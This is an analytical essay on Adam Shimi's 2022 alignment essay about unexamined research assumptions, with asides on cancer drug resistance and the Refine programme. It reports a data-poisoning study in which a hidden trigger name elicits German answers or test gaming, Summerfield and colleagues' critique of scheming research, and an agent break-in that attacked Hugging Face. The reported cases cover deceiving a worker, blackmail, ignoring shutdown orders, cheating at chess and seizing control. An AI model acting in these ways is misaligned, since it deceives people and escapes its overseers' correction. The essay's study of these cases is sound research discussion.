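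Doctors therefore began to block EGFR as well. *A New Era of Salvage-Line Treatment for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* reports that in a large trial called BEACON, 20% of previously treated patients responded to a pair of drugs that blocked both proteins, compared with 2% in the control group. *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer* describes a later trial of previously untreated patients, in which 60.9% responded to the pair plus chemotherapy and 40.0% to standard care. Neither trial directly compared blocking one protein with blocking both, but the results are what researchers would expect if EGFR was an important escape route.

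The case clearly fits the broad reading, because similar drugs aimed at the same mutation worked in one cancer and failed in another, and only the mechanism explains why. It fits the narrow reading less neatly, because a rebound within a day is too quick for resistant cells to have outgrown the rest. The feedback was already present in the cells. Resistance to the drug combinations fits the narrow reading better. Ahronian and Corcoran write that the first resistance mechanisms researchers identified all reactivated the same pathway, so tumours under treatment had several ways to reach the same result.

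*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026), published after Shimi's essay, fits only the broad reading. It found that diluting poisoned data, meaning training examples that give a model some unwanted habit, with clean examples can strengthen the effect, when one would expect it to weaken. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. But a copy trained on these lists and 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name.

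Extra training explains little of this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The effect also appeared when the poisoned examples showed a more worrying habit, a model gaming its tests under an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, a model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, it gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time.

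An everyday case helps with the explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose. Someone who eats shellfish only at one restaurant, and always falls ill afterwards, can't tell which to blame. A few healthy meals there without shellfish would settle it. In the poisoned data, number lists and Michael always occur together. Training links German mostly to the number lists, because this takes a smaller adjustment, and so ordinary questions don't bring it out. The clean lists break that link and leave Michael as the likely cause. The researchers express this as

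L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where L is the share of the habit that a question mentioning Michael brings out, and nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, while a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Another 100,000 closely matched clean examples raise it to 0.76, but unrelated ones leave it at 0.03. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the resemblance to the measured 72% proves little. Their formula also fails to explain why a very large dose of poison sometimes works by itself.

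The model did not answer in German before the clean data arrived, so no optimizer was getting around an obstacle to restore an earlier result. A researcher who watched only for AIs that evade control would miss this kind of failure. The formula comes from a linear model, which predicts behaviour from a weighted sum of two features, so Shimi was right to reject "linear" as a name for what is easy to predict. The language models in these experiments were small, however, and nobody yet knows how strong the effect is in the largest ones.

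### How the assumptions affect one another

Shimi believes that the failure of one assumption can undermine another. For example, he links the lack of a bound on damage to a loss of iterability. He is right if he means only that developers can't guarantee themselves a second try, but it doesn't follow that the first failure will be fatal. Knowing a bound wouldn't always help either, because it might be too high, as it is for the damage the world's nuclear arsenals could do.

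Shimi also writes that the lack of iterability undermines direct access. This is slightly muddled, because researchers would have no access to an AI that doesn't exist yet, even if they could safely fail many times later. Without iterability, they lose the option of waiting until the AI exists.

Shimi's remaining link is the most doubtful. He argues that open systems and non-Newtonian reactions both undermine relaxed ergodicity, because they create more ways for probabilities to shift. The July break-in, again not Shimi's own example, can illustrate the part about openness. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to contact the others. The chance that at least one tries is about 86%. Any attempts come to nothing if the agents are isolated, but otherwise more agents can join in. In the real case, according to METR, more than fifty agents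 had found the main message board within a few hours of its first message, which nobody would have predicted by studying an average agent alone.

But extra mechanisms can also make a system easier to predict. A cup of coffee in a large room is an open system, and its final temperature is predictable because of the room. A heated house reacts to an open window in a non-Newtonian way, because the thermostat turns up the heating, and that reaction keeps the temperature steady. An optimizer that takes any available route to its goal might be similar. Its route would be hard to forecast, but someone who knew the goal could forecast the outcome fairly well. Shimi's link therefore also requires that researchers don't know the AI's goal, which is often the case in alignment.

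## How the post was received and used

Shimi's essay attracted little discussion. It has a score of 25 on the Alignment Forum and 66 on LessWrong, a larger site that carries the same posts. It has eleven comments in all, while Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, posted the day before, has more than 700. *AGI Ruin* also comes first, with 158 links, in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, which ranks posts by how many later posts link to them.

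Shimi's essay drew few comments, but at least 23 later posts and comments link to it, not counting five copies on another forum. At least nine of the 23 came from Shimi or his colleagues, and all but three date from 2022. The essay seems to have been useful mainly to a small group, for less than a year.

Most of the readers who commented liked the post. One said it put their intuitions about the problem into words, and another bookmarked it to check their assumptions from time to time. Gordon Seidoh Worley wrote that the topic was important because unexamined assumptions can cause false negatives and, more worryingly, false positives. He presumably meant that researchers might reject a safe design or trust an unsafe one.

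The main complaint was that the essay didn't make clear who held the assumptions it listed. One reader couldn't tell whether they belonged to AI developers, alignment researchers, the AIs themselves or the people AI should serve. Shimi had introduced them with "Here is my current list", which made them look like his own beliefs. After finishing the essay, the reader understood that they were standard assumptions of science. The reader suggested that Shimi call them challenges and reverse the headings, so that "boundedness" would become "unboundedness" and "direct access" "lack of direct access".

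The reader is right that the list is confusing, but reversing the headings would change what Shimi asks of people. A newcomer would read "unboundedness" as a claim that AI has no useful limits, while "boundedness" leaves that question open. Reversed headings would suit Conjecture, which expected all six assumptions to fail, more than Shimi, who made the milder request for a debate. He could have avoided the confusion by writing "assumptions that scientists usually make" above the list.

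### Unbounded atomic optimization

In *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*, a Conjecture follow-up from 29 July 2022, Shimi tried to describe the danger itself as "unbounded atomic optimization". "Optimization" and "atomic" mean what they meant in the June post. "Unbounded" means that the amount of optimization is finite but has no known limit.

Shimi noticed that alignment researchers constantly argue about how AI might cause a disaster, yet their stories have much in common. In Yudkowsky's, an AI improves itself so quickly that people have no time to react. Christiano and Andrew Critch describe slower disasters, which people fail to stop because nearly everyone would have to agree to do so. In each story, something pushes the world very hard and nobody can interrupt it. Shimi was frustrated by people who dismissed the whole risk because they found Yudkowsky's version far-fetched. He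 pointed out that the general danger must be at least as likely as any one of the stories. For example, if three mutually exclusive stories each had a 10% chance, the general danger would have a 30% chance.

This is correct, but strong optimization does harm only if the target is also bad. Shimi gives an example of a harmless-looking target, in which somebody tells an AI to make sure that the United States produces 20 billion paperclips a year, about twice the current number. An AI could do this in many ordinary ways. But if it must also be as certain as possible of reaching the target and staying there, it always has more to do. Once it has raised its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, it might stockpile steel, and then take control of anyone who could close the factories.

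Shimi also used the idea to answer the researcher Alex Flint, who had asked how aligning an AI differs from aligning a society through laws or a company through policies and incentives. Shimi replied that laws and incentives work slowly enough for people to change course. Similarly, cathedral builders could watch cracks appear over decades and repair them.

This works well for a company, whose owners can change a bad bonus scheme next year, but less well for a society. Shimi himself counts a process as uninterruptible if people could stop it only by solving a very hard coordination problem. Burning fossil fuels arguably qualifies, although people have had decades to watch its effects. In Critch's story, the economy itself does the damage. So having time to change course doesn't mean that people will manage to, and the line between aligning AI and aligning a society is blurrier than Shimi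 suggests.

Shimi admitted that his description assumes the problem is hard. If each new AI is only slightly more powerful than the last, people might have time to adapt, and the optimization would no longer be atomic. Christiano and Barak expect something like this. He thought it looked more like wishful thinking than an argument, but gave no detailed reply.

The few commenters mostly objected to details. One found the idea useful but the word "atomic" unhelpful, because listeners always asked what it meant and the answer was "uninterruptible". Another disputed Shimi's claim that the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, assumed a hand-written AI that would improve itself. The commenter said the work was about clarifying concepts and needed no such assumption. Shimi conceded that he might be wrong but still suspected that the idea of a self-improving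 AI had influenced which questions people asked.

### Refine and Conjecture's verdict

Shimi also taught both ideas at Refine, an incubator for alignment researchers that he ran at Conjecture in 2022. Its five participants were meant to develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. By mid-August they had spent a week on readings, discussions and exercises about how researchers gain knowledge, with epistemological vigilance among the topics.

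In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi gives Refine's result as 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically new. Of the other three, one was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

Shimi blamed his recruitment and the way he ran the programme. He had advertised where people interested in AI safety already gathered, so there was "no way" he would get a linguist or a sociologist, although the programme taught an idea from a sociology textbook. He also thought he should have selected harder for people ready to work independently. During the programme, he and the participants had mostly discussed his two ideas and exchanged feedback. He now thought they should have started with a broad overview of existing research and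 more explicit exercises, such as finding as many holes as possible in models of alignment.

Shimi did see benefits from Refine. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. The participants became more productive, met many people in the field and published about 25 posts. All of them said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

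None of this is strong evidence about the essay. Even if the teaching had given each participant a 30% chance of producing a radically new agenda, there would still have been about a 17% chance that all five failed (0.7⁵). Vigilance also doesn't have to lead to original work, since a researcher could question every assumption carefully and then sensibly join an established project. The good reports are weak evidence too, because Refine had no comparison group and offered participants much besides Shimi's ideas. Shimi came to doubt that producing new agendas was the right goal, and Conjecture planned no second round.

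That same month, Conjecture's leaders assessed the company's work in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). They praised its epistemology team, which included Shimi, for taking on philosophical questions few others were studying, and said the team's work had clarified the company's strategy. But they concluded that this work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), who wrote the retrospective, were about as hard on their other research. They called the practical usefulness of one of their main technical results "negligible", and wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works". An essay about assumptions, like Shimi's, could hardly meet that standard. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internals of AI models, broadly agreed with them that Conjecture hadn't yet reached the core of the problem. Flint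 replied that progress in alignment had usually come from staring at the problem for a long time and, if so, eight months was a short time in which to judge the work.

### How to check an assumption

Shimi tells readers what to doubt but seldom how to resolve those doubts. His guidance is best on boundedness, where he lists three acceptable ways to proceed without a known limit. On closedness, he warns that it is hard to know which details researchers can safely ignore, but gives no further guidance. A newcomer who follows his advice could keep doubting indefinitely, or could doubt everything briefly and then carry on as before.

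Shimi came closer to a procedure in September 2022. *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) describes his team's interviews with a handful of alignment researchers, including Wentworth. The researchers often named the same difficult tasks: running experiments, turning intuitions into mathematics, combining separate insights and proving theorems. Shimi's team suspected that some of this work was unnecessary. Einstein, for instance, worked out relativity without new experiments, and Faraday found key principles of electromagnetism without much mathematics.

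Shimi calls such habits "cached methodologies", meaning rules about how research should proceed that people have stopped noticing, such as that one must prove a statement to learn whether it is true. He took the idea of therapy from Bachelard, who compared correcting scientific errors to psychoanalysis. The therapist asks what a researcher is trying to achieve and which habits they follow, then looks for past scientists who achieved similar things in other ways. Shimi also wanted to ask what purpose a habit serves and what might go wrong without it, because careless therapy could slow a researcher down.

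A former physicist objected that all of Shimi's historical examples involved at least one of the four activities. Physicists also divide their work, so a theorist who runs no experiments may depend on people who do. Shimi replied that he meant only that no single activity is always necessary, and the two mostly agreed.

The physicist also said that, as a doctoral student, they had accepted the assumptions of a small subfield without studying them as much as they wanted, partly because they had to keep publishing. They thought good reasoning depends above all on not having competing incentives. Bourdieu and his co-authors wanted sociologists to examine something similar in themselves. But a researcher who needs the next publication may not be able to act on anything the therapist finds.

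*Methodological Therapy* gives researchers better questions about methods, but not about the six assumptions. Shimi planned to try it on Conjecture's researchers and the Refine participants. Two months later, neither of Conjecture's retrospectives reported any results from this.

The best defence of the original essay is that no single procedure could test all six assumptions. An engineer measures a chip's power use to check whether it leaks information, while a computer scientist may need a proof to show that an attacker has limits. Shimi also called the essay only "a first step" for newcomers. That is fair, but he could still have shown how to check one assumption from start to finish. For example, someone testing a group of AI agents could write down the assumption that they can't communicate, then ask a colleague to try to smuggle a message between them.

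Shimi has since written mainly about method, on a blog called For Methods. In *A Methodologist's Apology* he argues that methods work by exploiting regularities in the world. For example, cooks can manage without scales because most cooking tolerates rough measurements, but bakers need them. On this view, alignment is hard because it lacks the regularities that people know how to exploit. He also borrows the phrase "citrus advice" from the programmer Jimmy Koppel. The phrase refers to British sailors, who learned that lemons prevented scurvy. Nobody knew that vitamin C was the reason, so the sailors later switched to limes and some fell ill again.

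Asking why a method works where it does is a better starting point than the 2022 list, because it gives a researcher something definite to look for before using the method elsewhere. The six assumptions then become six regularities that a method might need. But Shimi says he is still far from a full theory, and that alignment has made "next to no progress in ten years".

### Assumptions that make AI look more dangerous

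If any of Shimi's six assumptions is false, it makes alignment look easier than it is. Researchers can also make assumptions that make AI look more dangerous than it is, but Shimi lists none of these. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Lessons from a Chimp*, which they wrote independently of Shimi at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They examine claims that AI models already "scheme", or secretly and strategically pursue goals their makers don't want.

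They compare this research with attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which became famous as an invented phrase. But nobody had counted how often such combinations would turn up by chance. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, analysed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one "sentence" of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange.

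Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a TaskRabbit worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a third, a model blackmailed an employee in a fictional company, but the researchers had written the story so that the model had no other way to reach its goal. This is much like the children's sorting task in Shimi's essay.

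They propose better controls. For example, if a model sometimes ignores an order to shut down because it also has orders to finish a task, researchers could give another model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would be evidence of confusion about instructions, not a wish to survive. They do accept that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but they object that the same study also counted merely unexpected moves as cheating.

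They also point out that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit group of people who already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon. Shimi's list leaves out such doubts about the researchers themselves.

Shimi's defenders could reply that missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. If it is a hundred times as bad, precautions make sense once the danger is more than about 1% likely. This is a good reason to examine the comforting assumptions first. But as Summerfield and colleagues argue, the stakes should not affect how people judge the evidence. Someone who raises their probability estimate because a disaster would be terrible, and then demands precautions for the same reason, has counted the disaster's severity twice.

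None of the examples from Summerfield and colleagues refutes Shimi's six doubts, which he based on arguments about future AI and not on these experiments. But the examples suggest a seventh assumption for his list, that a model's behaviour in a staged test shows how it will behave elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. Their comparison also implies that a model that behaves well in a test may behave badly outside it, just as an actor can play a saint without being one.

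The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain away, because the agents attacked a real company without being told to. But even there, looking for a mundane motive was useful, because the investigators found one.
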